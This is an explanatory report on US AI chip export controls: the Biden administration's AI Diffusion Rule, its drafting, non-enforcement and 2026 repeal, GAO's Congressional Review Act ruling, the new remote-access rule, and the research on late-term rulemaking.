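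New administrations have also begun attacking older rules. From 2017, Trump's agencies asked courts to pause lawsuits against Obama-era rules so that no judge could uphold the rules, and suspended rules that companies did not yet have to obey. Davis Noll and Revesz predicted that later presidents would copy these methods. In *Presidential Transitions* (2022), they reported that Biden had done so, and had asked for pauses in many more cases that judges had already heard. Biden's lawyers also stopped defending some Trump rules in court, which led judges to strike them down.

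Agencies that skip steps to move faster risk losing in court. In a separate count, Davis Noll found that the first Trump administration's regulatory policies had a 23% success rate in court. Even so, Davis Noll and Revesz estimate that a one-term president now has about two years, instead of about three and a half, to issue rules that a successor of the other party can't quickly undo. The CRA reaches back roughly six months, a lawsuit can take two years, and some rules have compliance dates years away.

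### Are late rules worse made?

Steven Balla and colleagues expected agencies to cut short public participation when time was running out. They sampled rules that had gone through White House review around the four changes of party between 2000 and 2021, and read the Federal Register documents for each. After discarding unclear records, they had 924 rules.

Late rules got at least as much consultation as other rules. Their comment periods averaged 85 days, against 79 for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Agencies extended the comment period for 25% of late rules and 16% of the rest, and held hearings equally often for both. Late rules proposed before the last two years of a presidential term had the most consultation, with comment periods averaging 139 days. Rules proposed after 1 June of an election year and finished just outside the late period, or never finished, also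 got no less consultation than others.

Extensive consultation does not guarantee that a rule will survive. Trump's EPA spent years on a rule restricting its use of scientific studies whose underlying data were not public. It extended the comment period, held a hearing and published a revised proposal before finishing the rule in January 2021, but a federal court then threw the rule out.

The critics have a better case on the quality of analysis. Agencies must estimate the costs and benefits of their largest rules, and several studies cited by Balla and colleagues found that these estimates were weaker for late rules. Balla and colleagues suggest that agencies are careful about consultation because a court may strike down a rule if they skip it.

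White House reviewers also have to work faster. They completed 57 reviews in November 2016, 26% above the monthly pace for the rest of that year. In December 2015, Howard Shelanski, who ran the review office, had urged agencies to finish their top priorities by the following summer because a rush could lower quality and strain the reviewers. But the number of finished reviews doesn't measure how carefully anyone read the drafts. Beermann thought a rule's quality was very hard to measure. One could compare each rule's expected benefits with its costs, but those figures come from the same hurried estimates that the critics distrust.

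### How far this applies to export controls

Balla and colleagues excluded interim final rules, which BIS often uses for chip controls, so their finding that late rules get normal comment periods does not apply to them. They leave open whether agencies use interim final rules more often after an election. O'Connell's data are a closer match because they include rules issued without prior comment, and the files for her later article, *Agency Rulemaking and Political Transitions*, list interim rules separately up to 2010. But the data combine rules from across the government, and a spike in farm or health rules is weak evidence of when BIS acts.

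The reasons repeals are rare are even weaker for chip controls. A repeal takes far less staff time because BIS is exempt from the comment requirement and from most lawsuits. Sunk costs also matter less, because a chip exporter who no longer needs a license saves money on the next sale, while a factory that has already installed a filter gains little when the rule requiring it is repealed.

The CRA figures also understate the risk to a chip control, because BIS can repeal one without Congress. The two-year estimate does not fit chip controls either, because it depends on lawsuits and comment periods that BIS rarely faces. BIS can legally remove a three-year-old chip control almost as easily as one issued last week, though companies and allied governments may have come to rely on the older one.

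Beermann's explanation probably applies to the bureau's routine work, such as corrections and technical updates, which a new administration has little reason to reverse. A disputed control's chances of survival depend much more on whether the new leadership wants to keep it.

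## Why was the AI Diffusion Rule issued in the last week of a presidency?

The Biden administration released the AI Diffusion Rule on Monday 13 January 2025, a week before Donald Trump took office. Its officials had been working on the rule for about a year, and the timing seems to have resulted more from slow, contentious drafting than from a plan to finish at the last moment. When time ran short, they published the rule instead of handing over a draft, but scheduled compliance to begin after the inauguration, which left Trump to decide whether anyone would have to comply.

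### What the rule required

Earlier chip controls applied to particular countries and companies based in them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a license to send leading AI chips anywhere in the world, including to close allies, but exempted most sales. The bureau wanted to keep the largest clusters of chips, and the most advanced models trained on them, in places where theft or misuse was least likely.

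Companies based in 18 favoured countries could keep buying unlimited chips for use in those countries. Twelve were in Europe: Britain, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Ireland, Belgium, the Netherlands, Sweden, Norway, Denmark and Finland. The other six were Canada, Japan, Taiwan, South Korea, Australia and New Zealand. Buyers had to certify that they would not pass the chips to outsiders, or rent outsiders enough computing power to train a frontier model. The strict chip rules for the 22 arms-embargoed countries and Macau did not change.

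Every other country, from India to Switzerland, fell into a middle group. Buyers there could get the chips in several ways, each with a limit measured in TPP. Dividing a limit by 15,832, the H200's TPP, gives the rough number of H200s it allowed.

| Route for a middle-group buyer | Limit in TPP | H200s, roughly | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders | 26.9 million a year for each buyer | 1,700 | No license, but the buyer certifies its total and BIS gets notice |
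| Ordinary license | 790 million for each country, 2025–2027 | 50,000 | BIS normally approves until the country reaches its limit, then refuses |
| License, with a government agreement | Up to 1,580 million for each country | 100,000 | The government commits to protecting the chips |
| Approved national data centre operator | 633 million for each company in each country in early 2025, rising to 5,064 million in 2027 | 40,000, rising to 320,000 | The company passes a security review |

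Under the rule, a Polish cloud company could have bought 1,000 H200s in 2025 without a license. An order for 20,000 would have needed a license, which BIS would normally have granted, but the order would have used up 40% of Poland's three-year limit. To get 100,000, the company would have had to become an approved operator, and the limit for approved operators would have reached 100,000 chips at the end of the year. BIS set that limit about 12 months behind the cluster size it thought the most advanced models would need.

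Cloud companies based in the United States or the 18 favoured countries could apply once for permission to build data centres almost anywhere. In return, they had to keep at least three-quarters of their AI computing power in the United States and those 18 countries, and could put no more than 7% in any other single country. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States.

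The rule also covered model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who obtains the weights can run the model and remove its safeguards. BIS required a license to export the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Winter-Levy (2025), in *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI’s Global Spread*, noted that no existing model reached that threshold. BIS exempted published weights and the weights of any closed model less capable than the best open one, so the threshold would rise as open models improved. Foreign customers could still use the most powerful models online, because that does not require sending them the weights.

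### A year of drafting

The idea for the rule grew out of the October 2023 controls, in which BIS began requiring licenses for chip sales to Middle Eastern countries with close ties to China. According to Winter-Levy, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment think tank, the Emirati technology company G42 then negotiated for months before dropping its Chinese investments, removing its Huawei equipment and taking Microsoft as a partner in exchange for access to NVIDIA chips. US officials were pleased with the result but thought such deals were too slow to repeat country by country, and wanted a standard procedure.

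Biden officials also had two worries that case-by-case licensing did not resolve. Chinese companies were buying chips through subsidiaries in countries without controls, according to press reports that BIS found credible. And Gulf states with plenty of money and energy might attract the data centres that American companies use to train their best models. Fox Business' *Biden White House announces 'final rule' on AI chip exports* reported that Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, wanted that capacity to stay in the United States or with its closest allies and not move abroad "like chips and batteries".

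BIS says it studied the problem over "the past year" with the departments of Defense, Energy and State and the intelligence agencies. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes ten months of consultation with companies, allied governments and members of both parties in Congress, so the consultation began around March 2024. In October 2024, before the election, BIS created the status of approved data centre operator, which the January rule split into national and worldwide versions.

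The departments did not easily agree on the rule. Winter-Levy calls the process long and "at times contentious", and attributes many of the rule's exceptions to compromises. In Bloomberg News' *Biden Aide*, Sullivan also acknowledged internal debates about how to calibrate it. The best-documented dispute was over the 2023 controls. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) reports that the Commerce Department, under Secretary Gina Raimondo, wanted to let NVIDIA keep selling China a fairly powerful chip, but three other departments and the White House overruled it. In December 2024, a month before she presented the new rule, Raimondo called trying to hold China back "a fool's errand".

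The draft had leaked by the first days of January. Ken Glueck, an Oracle vice president, attacked it in a blog post on 5 January, in enough detail that Breaking Defense's *White House tries to tighten AI export controls amidst industry outrage* concluded he had read a nearly final text. By contrast, the House committee that studies competition with the Chinese Communist Party had urged the administration on 2 January to go ahead. The published controls on model weights were lighter than the leaked versions had suggested, but it is not clear whether lobbying was the reason.

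Biden officials indicated that they had consulted Trump's team about the rule, according to Clifford Chance's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) and the Trade Compliance Resource Hub. Because this is the outgoing side's account, it is weak evidence that anyone on the incoming side had accepted the rule.

### Was it hastily drafted?

Departments argued over the policy for a year before the Biden administration issued the rule. The Wire China, which interviewed more than two dozen current and former officials for its history of the controls, writes that the administration "rushed out" the rule, a description that fits the last stage better than the policy as a whole.

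The rule's text shows signs of a hurried finish. One passage sets a presumption of denial for every license application involving the most advanced model weights, but the next page sets a presumption of approval for the 18 favoured countries. The country limits are totals for 2025 to 2027, but BIS planned to track them by adding up the chips it licensed "in a given calendar year". It also planned to count exports from 13 January, although many countries in the middle group would not need licenses until 15 May. BIS could have fixed such slips in a later version, which is one purpose of an interim rule.

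It is less clear that BIS was ready to run the scheme. The bureau expected the rule to add only 800 submissions to its paperwork, though it would have to license exports worldwide, review the security of data centre operators and keep a running count of chips for each country. *The US AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), from the United States Studies Centre in Australia, notes that BIS's staff had barely grown in recent years, while the average time to process a license application had reached 38 days in 2023. Winter-Levy thought much of the rule's reasoning was sound but warned of excessive delays unless the bureaucracy ran the scheme competently.

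Some of the rule's disputed choices probably had nothing to do with haste. In *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule*, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025) count the short list of favoured countries among the Biden administration's mistakes because it left out partners such as Israel, Poland, Portugal and Switzerland. Officials had months to decide which countries to include.

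### A schedule that reached into the next presidency

The rule took effect on 13 January, but exporters had until 15 May to start complying, and the public had until the same day to comment. Shipments already on their way on 15 May could arrive without a new license until 16 June. Data centre operators had until 15 January 2026 to meet some of the security standards.

BIS said it allowed the 120-day wait because the rule was new and put worldwide requirements on a fast-growing industry, which needed time to read and respond to them. Raimondo similarly told reporters that the rule was very complex and that she fully expected the next administration might change it in response to comments, as Good Morning America (2025) reported. According to Nextgov's *Commerce announces new export control on US AI products* (2025), she hoped Trump's team would use that period to listen to experts. Michael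 Horowitz, a former Biden Pentagon official, told Breaking Defense he understood that officials had lengthened the comment period because of industry's concerns.

The administration issued the rule instead of leaving a draft for Trump's appointees to finish, and officials said there was no time to lose. In Defense One's *New AI-export rule aims to ease sales to allies, limit leaks to others* (2025), a senior White House official estimated that American models were only six to 18 months ahead of Chinese ones, and said that "every minute counts". The 120-day wait before anyone had to comply weakens that argument. The argument is stronger if companies change their plans as soon as they expect a rule, and NVIDIA complained that this one was "already undercutting U.S. interests" before it could be enforced.

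The Washington Times (2025) saw a political motive, to make the next administration work from Biden's blueprint. This is plausible, because new appointees can drop a draft without telling anyone, while a rule with a compliance date of 15 May forced them to make a public decision by then. Biden gave a foreign policy speech on the day of the release and urged his successors to "carry forward" his AI policies, according to the Lexington Institute's *Biden's Parting Shot on AI*. Officials may well have wanted both the rule and the pressure it would put on Trump's team. But they also made the rule easy for that team to change, because nothing in it would bind exporters until the new president had been in office for almost four months.

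### Objections and replies

Outside the government, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, and Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, praised the rule's approach in the *Wall Street Journal*. Officials presented the rule as a relief for ordinary buyers. One told reporters that many countries had waited a long time for licenses for as few as 64 chips, and the White House said that the overwhelming majority of orders were small enough not to need a license.

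NVIDIA and Oracle lobbied hardest against it. They mainly argued that buyers in the middle group would turn to Chinese suppliers. Glueck predicted that the draft would shrink the global chip market for American firms by 80% and hand it to the Chinese. Daniel Castro, vice president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, made a milder argument. He said that making countries choose between the United States and China would alienate partners and strengthen China's position, TechTarget reported.

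Officials had debated this danger for much of the previous year, and they replied that China had no chips to spare. Huawei did not appear to have equipped a single data centre outside China with its own advanced AI chips, and Chinese companies were still stockpiling and smuggling in Western ones. Winter-Levy found this convincing in the short term, but expected American leverage to weaken once China could make advanced chips in large numbers. Glueck's 80% figure is hard to believe in any case, because most of the world's AI computing capacity was already in the United States and the favoured countries could go on buying.

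NVIDIA also objected to the burden and to the way the government had written the rule. Its head of government affairs, Ned Finkle, called the rule a "200+ page regulatory morass, drafted in secret and without proper legislative review". The public version had 168 pages, so Finkle may have been working from a leaked draft, which would weaken his complaint about secrecy. Congress had already given the executive branch the power to write such rules without a vote or a public proposal, although this rule covered the whole world and used that power much more broadly than earlier controls had. Finkle also said the rule would control technology found in ordinary gaming PCs. BIS had addressed most of that concern by extending an existing exception for chips not designed or marketed for data centres to every country outside the arms-embargoed group and Macau.

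The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, said it was "deeply disappointed". Winter-Levy pointed out that companies like these had sales and planned data centres to protect, but did not think their concerns were only self-interested.

Governments in the middle group had a different grievance. The group included 19 of NATO's 32 members, among them Poland and Portugal, as well as India, which Washington was courting as a partner in Asia. Winter-Levy warned that countries could see the security conditions as an attempt to impose American values and entrench American companies. The United States Studies Centre reports that allies, too, criticised the rule for its vague language and limited enforceability.

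Officials could answer that the limits would matter only to the few countries planning very large data centres, and that a government could double its limit by signing an agreement with the United States. BIS had chosen the 18 exempt countries because they had safeguards against diversion and companies likely to use advanced AI in ways that served common interests. It did not explain how any other ally had fallen short, so countries such as Poland and Portugal had little idea what to fix.

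Republicans were split on the rule. Many who wanted a harder line on China supported it, but others attacked it, and Senator Ted Cruz of Texas was considering using the Congressional Review Act to overturn it. Horowitz thought Trump's choice would depend on whether he listened more to the China hawks or to his allies in the technology industry. NVIDIA appealed to Trump directly, crediting his first administration with laying the foundation for America's success in AI. Sullivan expected Trump to adjust the details and keep the core, and said he would be surprised if the new team decided after 120 days that it did not need the rule at all. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

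## What happened to the AI Diffusion Rule under the next president?

The Trump administration never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule, but took 22 months to repeal it. In May 2025, two days before exporters had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it later. The text stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations, the official collection of federal rules, until BIS repealed it on 19 November 2026 as part of a new set of chip controls. Before the repeal, BIS drafted one replacement and withdrew it, and GAO concluded that Commerce should have sent its non-enforcement policy to Congress.

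### The announcement of May 2025

The new administration left Biden's rule unchanged for 16 weeks. The regulatory freeze did not cover it, and companies and foreign governments complained as the 15 May compliance date approached. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told a Senate hearing in early May that the rule had signalled to 120 countries that they might not be able to count on the United States for AI, according to ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*.

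On 13 May Commerce announced that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, had instructed enforcement officials not to apply the rule, which the department called "ill-conceived and counterproductive". It said a formal repeal and a replacement would follow. Commerce gave no details of the replacement, though Kessler said it would share AI with trusted countries and keep it from adversaries. The announcement came two days before the public comment period was due to end.

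The release left the rule's legal status unclear. Commerce had "announced" a rescission according to the web version, but had "initiated" one according to a PDF dated 12 May. On 16 May Akin Gump, in *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025), told clients that BIS had published an updated release. Commerce had not rescinded the rule, although ABC News reported that it had, and the department later told GAO that it had only begun the process.

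BIS kept its older chip controls, so exporters still needed licenses for China, for most of the Middle East and for companies anywhere with a Chinese headquarters or parent, as Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* explains. BIS also issued three guidance documents that pointed towards a tougher line on China. In one, it warned that using advanced Chinese chips such as Huawei's Ascend "risks violating" American export rules. In another, it advised exporters on how to keep chips from being diverted.

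The third concerned data centres that rent out computing power. BIS told exporters to treat it as a red flag if such a data centre trained AI models for companies from China or another arms-embargoed country, because the models might serve weapons programmes or military intelligence. A foreign company that trained such a model could be added to the Entity List. Eighteen months later, BIS required licenses for much of this business.

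### A rule on the books that nobody enforced

After May 2025 the regulations still contained a worldwide license requirement. BIS had promised not to apply it, but could have quickly withdrawn that promise. According to the law firm Pillsbury, companies had to decide for themselves how much risk to take.

BIS had also included older controls in the new rule. Since November 2023 it had required a license to send advanced chips anywhere in the world to a company with its headquarters or parent in China, another arms-embargoed country or Macau. In January 2025 it moved this requirement, for the most powerful chips, into the section containing the new worldwide scheme. When BIS stopped enforcing the scheme, some exporters could not tell whether the older control still applied, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau Headquartered*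 (2026).

Suppose an exporter wanted to ship H200s to the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese cloud company. Under the 2023 control, the exporter needed a license because the parent company was Chinese. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, it needed one because the rule covered exports to any foreign country. If BIS was no longer enforcing any of the section, the exporter needed no license, and a Chinese company could have bought the chips freely outside China. BIS did not intend that, and Mondaq's summary in May 2025 treated the 2023 control as still in force. But BIS did not issue guidance confirming this until 2026.

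Non-enforcement also works poorly for a rule that grants permissions. The AI Diffusion Rule contained new license exceptions, which let exporters make certain shipments without applying for a license. An agency's promise not to punish violations leaves companies unsure whether they can rely on a new exception. GAO later concluded that the non-enforcement policy had suspended eligibility for the exceptions along with the restrictions.

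### A replacement that lasted 15 days

In the government's spring 2025 agenda of planned rules, BIS wrote that it would rescind "portions" of the AI Diffusion Rule and issue "a more streamlined framework" for using American AI technology abroad. The White House review office received the resulting rule, now called "AI Action Plan Implementation" after the administration's AI strategy, on 26 February 2026, as Chemical Facility Security News reported in *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026). On 13 March the review office announced that BIS had withdrawn it.

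The government never published the draft. According to Tom's Hardware's *US govt revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*, it would have required foreign companies to make investments, and an American official told Reuters that it had never got beyond an early stage. But BIS had submitted it to the White House as a final rule, so either the draft was unfinished when BIS sent it or the official was playing down a plan that had met resistance.

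BIS then planned to repeal the AI Diffusion Rule formally by the end of the 2026 fiscal year, on 30 September 2026, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls* (2026). It missed that deadline by seven weeks.

### Why GAO treated the announcement as a rule

In November 2025 Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, asked GAO whether the May press release was a rule under the Congressional Review Act (CRA). If it was, Congress could vote to overturn it. GAO asked Commerce for its legal views, received them in January 2026 and published its decision on 12 May.

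GAO analysed the planned repeal separately from the promise not to enforce. It found that Congress could not yet review the repeal, because Commerce had taken none of the steps to carry it out. Commerce had told GAO that the rule would stay in the Code until the process was complete.

The promise not to enforce had taken effect at once, so GAO tested it against the CRA's definition of a rule, which comes from the Administrative Procedure Act, and concluded that it met the definition. Under that definition, a rule is an agency statement that has future effect and implements, interprets or prescribes law or policy. Commerce had made the promise under powers that Congress had given it, and had not simply passed on an order from the president. The promise applied to everyone the AI Diffusion Rule covered and to their future exports, and it reversed the previous administration's policy.

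Commerce objected that the press release was only an opening step. It cited *Soundboard Association v. FTC*, a 2018 case in which the D.C. Circuit held that people can sue over an agency's action only once the agency has finished deciding and its decision has legal consequences. GAO replied that this test determines when a private party can go to court, whereas the CRA exists to let Congress oversee agencies. GAO also did not consider the policy provisional. In 2024 it had found that draft guidance from another Commerce agency was not a rule, because that agency was still collecting comments and planned to revise the text. By contrast, Commerce had not invited comments on its instruction to enforcement staff or set up a process for revising it.

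Commerce also argued that it had only told the public how it would use its enforcement discretion. The CRA exempts internal procedures that do not substantially affect outsiders. Commerce cited a 2018 Justice Department memo on prosecuting everyone who entered the country illegally, and the end of a programme that had sent some migrants back to Mexico to wait for their hearings. GAO had found that the CRA covered neither, because immigration law still determined the migrants' rights. By contrast, GAO reasoned, Commerce was acting as if the AI Diffusion Rule no longer existed, so the rule's license and reporting requirements no longer had any practical effect. Commerce had also told GAO that the policy would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties", which GAO cited as evidence that the policy affected outsiders.

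A 2024 GAO decision on student loans is harder to distinguish. The Education Department had said that for 12 months it would not tell credit bureaus about missed payments or treat the borrowers as being in default. GAO decided that Congress could not review the policy because the payments were still due. Commerce could similarly argue that the AI Diffusion Rule was still law. GAO answered that interest on the loans kept building up and the penalties would return after a year, whereas exporters who ignored the AI Diffusion Rule lost nothing, and Commerce never meant to apply it. The distinction is reasonable but one of degree, and an agency that gave its pause an end date might escape review.

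The Senate printed the decision in the Congressional Record on 18 May 2026 (congress.wiki, 2026), which started the time limits for a vote to overturn the policy. President Trump could have vetoed a resolution to overturn it. None became law, and Commerce kept the policy in place until it repealed the rule. If Congress had overturned the policy, opponents could have argued that the CRA barred BIS from repealing the rule, because a repeal would be "substantially the same" as the refusal to enforce it.

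### Who gained from the delay?

The press release had the practical effect of a repeal in a day, before the administration's departments had agreed on a replacement. But BIS could have formally repealed the rule almost as quickly, because ECRA exempts the agency from notice and comment.

The administration may have had several reasons for not formally repealing the rule. A bare repeal would have had to put the 2023 control on Chinese-owned companies back where it had been. The administration also wanted to keep some of the rule, as its agenda entry suggests, and may have expected to finish a replacement sooner than it did.

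Not enforcing the rule also left the administration free to make deals with individual countries, though it has not given this as a reason for the delay. Trump visited the Middle East the week of the announcement, and that month the United States signed an AI cooperation framework with the United Arab Emirates, which would have been in the middle group under the AI Diffusion Rule. In July 2026 the bureau approved the Emirati government and certain companies to receive advanced AI chips without licenses, according to BIS's *News and Updates* (2026). In return, the UAE reaffirmed a promise to match its spending on AI infrastructure with investments in the United States.

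Many other governments welcomed the end of the limits. Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesperson, told reporters that the rule would have downgraded dozens of countries to "second-tier status", and that EU members should be able to buy American chips without limit. But the governments had lost a published set of conditions, including an offer to double the limit for countries that signed an agreement with Washington. After May 2025 they did not know whether the next scheme would bring quotas, demands for investment or neither.

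Chinese companies could also go on renting American chips in other countries. The best-known supplier is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents them computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia. It has reportedly bought more than $4 billion of NVIDIA's advanced chips, according to AP's *Bessent Blames Lutnick's Commerce Department For Not Restricting Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). Under the AI Diffusion Rule, large purchases for countries such as Malaysia would have needed a license. BIS might still have granted those licenses, since it had planned to approve most applications until a country reached its limit.

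### The repeal and the new controls

BIS repealed the AI Diffusion Rule in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, which the Federal Register published on 19 November 2026. The new rule "formally rescinds" the earlier regulations and adds that the AI Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced". It uses "Super Intelligence" where earlier rules had "artificial intelligence", because an executive order had changed the term.

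The rule came at a difficult moment for the administration. Jensen Huang had resigned as NVIDIA's chief executive a week earlier, after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, WOKV reported in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*. American officials suspect Megaspeed of diverting chips to China. The company said in December 2025 that there was "no evidence" of this.

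Before November, according to WilmerHale, an exporter already needed a license if a Chinese company rented remote access to more than half of a data centre's computing power. The threshold in the new rule is much lower. An exporter needs a license for any advanced chips if it knows that they are going to a data centre that supplies, or will supply, more than 12 million TPP (about 750 H100s) to companies based in China, another arms-embargoed country or Macau.

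Suppose a Japanese operator orders 2,000 H200s. It plans to rent 500 of them to a Chinese company, and another 300 to a Korean company that will use them to train a model for the same Chinese company. The rule counts indirect access too, so the total is:

800 × 15,832 = 12,665,600 TPP

This is above the threshold, so the exporter needs a license before shipping the chips to the data centre. Splitting the work between two sites would not remove this requirement if they share computing tasks, because BIS adds up the power of "linked data centers". If the operator signed up the Chinese company only after the chips had arrived, the operator itself would need the license.

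Exporters must find out who the data centre's customers are. If the operator cannot or will not say, the exporter must resolve that red flag before going ahead. BIS exempted computing power used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops, as long as the exporter reports the arrangement.

Data centres that already supplied large amounts of computing power to these companies have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a license, or they "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale notes that BIS did not define the "significant" amount that triggers this duty, although it seems to have meant 12 million TPP. BIS also did not identify which existing prohibition such a license would lift.

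BIS also began requiring licenses for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it saw an "unacceptable risk" of diversion. About 40 countries already faced this requirement, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). Companies with an American headquarters or parent can still receive chips in the five countries without a license if the exporter files monthly reports. The commerce secretary can add more countries after consulting the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser. BIS warned that governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or a lower status under American export rules.

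### How the new rule compares with the old one

| | AI Diffusion Rule | Remote access rule |
|---|---|---|
| License needed for | Chips going anywhere, with exemptions for most sales | Chips going to about 45 countries, to Chinese and similar companies anywhere, and to data centres that rent them more than the threshold |
| Main threshold | 26.9 million TPP a year for each buyer | 12 million TPP supplied to restricted companies |
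| Limits for each country | Yes, for the middle group | None |
| Model weights | License needed for the most advanced closed models | No control |
| Approved data centre operators | Two kinds, national and worldwide | BIS abolished the status |
| Time to comply | 120 days for most provisions | None for most new shipments, 90 days for data centres already serving restricted companies |

WilmerHale calls the new threshold "notably low", because the AI Diffusion Rule let companies export small orders with more than twice as much computing power without a license. But BIS would have counted all the chips that a buyer received in a year toward the old threshold, whoever used them, whereas under the remote access rule it counts only the computing power that reaches companies from the restricted countries.

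A Polish cloud company with 10,000 H200s and no Chinese customers would have needed a license under the AI Diffusion Rule but does not need one now. If it rented 800 of those chips to a Chinese company, its supplier would need a license under the remote access rule. The title *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* therefore exaggerates how similar the two rules are, although both apply worldwide and depend on exporters to check their customers.

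BIS will judge license applications for renting case by case. It generally presumes denial when the same Chinese companies want to buy the most powerful chips, so the new policy is still more lenient towards renting than buying.

BIS kept two parts of the AI Diffusion Rule, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). One is a license exception for advanced computing manufacturing. The other is the worldwide reach of American controls on chips that foreign companies make with American technology. BIS also abolished the status of approved data centre operator, which it had created in October 2024, before the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025.

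### Does BIS have the power to regulate renting?

BIS had advised for years that providing computing power was not an export. To regulate it without new legislation, BIS tied the license to the chips rather than the service. When a data centre starts using its chips for a restricted customer, BIS treats the change of use as a "transfer (in-country)", which the 2018 act lets it control. It describes the new license requirement as "a logical extension of existing controls".

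Congress seemed to think BIS needed more authority. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act on 12 January 2026 to give BIS power over remote access, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). Its sponsor, the New York Republican Michael Lawler, had told Congress that "physical export controls" did not cover access through the cloud. A company could cite the unenacted bill as evidence that existing law does not give BIS this power.

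A company challenging the rule in court would still struggle, because it would have to show that BIS had acted wholly outside its powers, and the 2018 act does not clearly forbid what BIS did. Doubt about BIS's authority might matter more to a later administration, which could cite it as a reason to repeal the rule.

### The dispute over who wrote it

BIS published the remote access rule in Kessler's name, but said in its press release that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it. Christopher Padilla, a former under secretary of commerce, called this unprecedented and said it might mean that cooperation between departments on export controls had broken down. UA.News reported his comments in *US restricts Chinese companies’ remote access to AI chips*, which summarises a South China Morning Post report.

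The departments had quarrelled in public the week before. On 13 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained that Commerce had not put Megaspeed on the Entity List, although the Treasury, State and Defense departments and the US Trade Representative had favoured listing it for months. "Commerce has the pen," he told CNBC. Horsley (2026), in *New rule aims to close loophole on chip exports*, attributes the conflict partly to the departments' different roles, since Commerce promotes American sales abroad while the Treasury wanted a tougher line on China.

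President Trump did not take sides when the rule came out on 16 November, saying he understood both views. He suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed acting on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China. Trump left that day for Asia, where he expected to meet the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping.

Who wrote the rule probably makes no legal difference, because Commerce still issued it. But it could affect how the rule works, because BIS will receive the license applications and can decide how strictly to enforce the new duties, and its leaders have publicly distanced themselves from the text.

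Members of Congress from both parties are looking into the department's decisions on NVIDIA's exports. Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Richard Neal, both Democrats, demanded that Lutnick preserve his records, and Republican committee chairmen asked Kessler to appear before them. Lutnick has agreed to testify to the Senate Banking Committee on 10 December 2026, according to a CBS News report cited in Financial Express' *Why is US Treasury secy Bessent criticising Commerce chief Lutnick*. BIS is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January 2027.

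## Which other technology rules from the same weeks survived, and why?

The AI Diffusion Rule was one of many technology rules that the Biden administration issued between the November 2024 election and the inauguration. Several of the others survived. The Trump administration kept a December 2024 control on memory chips and a January 2025 set of duties on chip factories, and it made the factory duties stricter in November 2026. It is also applying a ban on Chinese technology in cars. The surviving rules mainly targeted China and seem to have had bipartisan support, but there are too few cases to show how much either feature mattered.

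Two days after the inauguration, the law firm Wilson Sonsini gave its clients a list of rules the previous administration had issued late in its term, including the chip controls. The Treasury had begun restricting American investment in Chinese companies that work on chips, quantum technology and AI, and the Justice Department had finalized limits on giving China and other countries access to Americans' bulk personal data. BIS had added 188 companies and organisations to the Entity List in five rules. The firm thought restrictions on China were most likely to last, because the two administrations had largely agreed on them.

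The rules that matter most for a comparison with the AI Diffusion Rule had reached different stages when Trump took office.

| Rule | Stage on 20 January 2025 | Effect of the freeze | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory and chipmaking tools (December 2024) | In force, compliance complete since 31 December | None | Memory control still on the control list |
| Duties on chip factories and packagers (January 2025) | In effect, compliance due on 31 January | None | In force and stricter |
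| Biotechnology instruments (January 2025) | In force since 16 January | None | Uncertain |
| Connected vehicles (January 2025) | Published, due to take effect on 17 March | Commerce could consider a postponement | In force |
| AI Diffusion Rule (January 2025) | In effect, compliance due on 15 May | None | Repealed |
| Reporting by AI developers (September 2024) | Proposal | BIS needed the new leadership's approval to finish it | Never finished |

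### Memory chips and chipmaking tools

An AI chip can work only as fast as data reaches it, so makers place stacks of very fast memory, called high-bandwidth memory, beside the processor. American controls on AI hardware focused on processors until December 2024, according to Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory*. BIS extended them to the memory in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). The same rule also tightened controls on the machines that make advanced chips, because China would not need to buy AI chips if it could make its own.

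Many of these machines come from other countries. The United States claims authority over some goods made entirely abroad if their makers used American technology, and BIS used that claim in two new ways. For one group of tools, it required a license to send foreign-made machines to China, the other arms-embargoed countries or Macau. For almost all other chipmaking tools, it required a license only when the buyer was one of 16 listed companies that it linked to advanced chip production. Both requirements could cover a foreign machine merely because it contained an American chip, and BIS told exporters to presume that every such machine contained one. According to Mondaq, the rule touches virtually every chipmaking tool in the world. BIS exempted tools from some friendly countries with similar controls of their own.

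A companion rule added 140 names to the Entity List. Most were Chinese, but some were Japanese, South Korean or Singaporean, according to Mondaq's *New Rules Further Restrict China's Access To Semiconductor Technology*.

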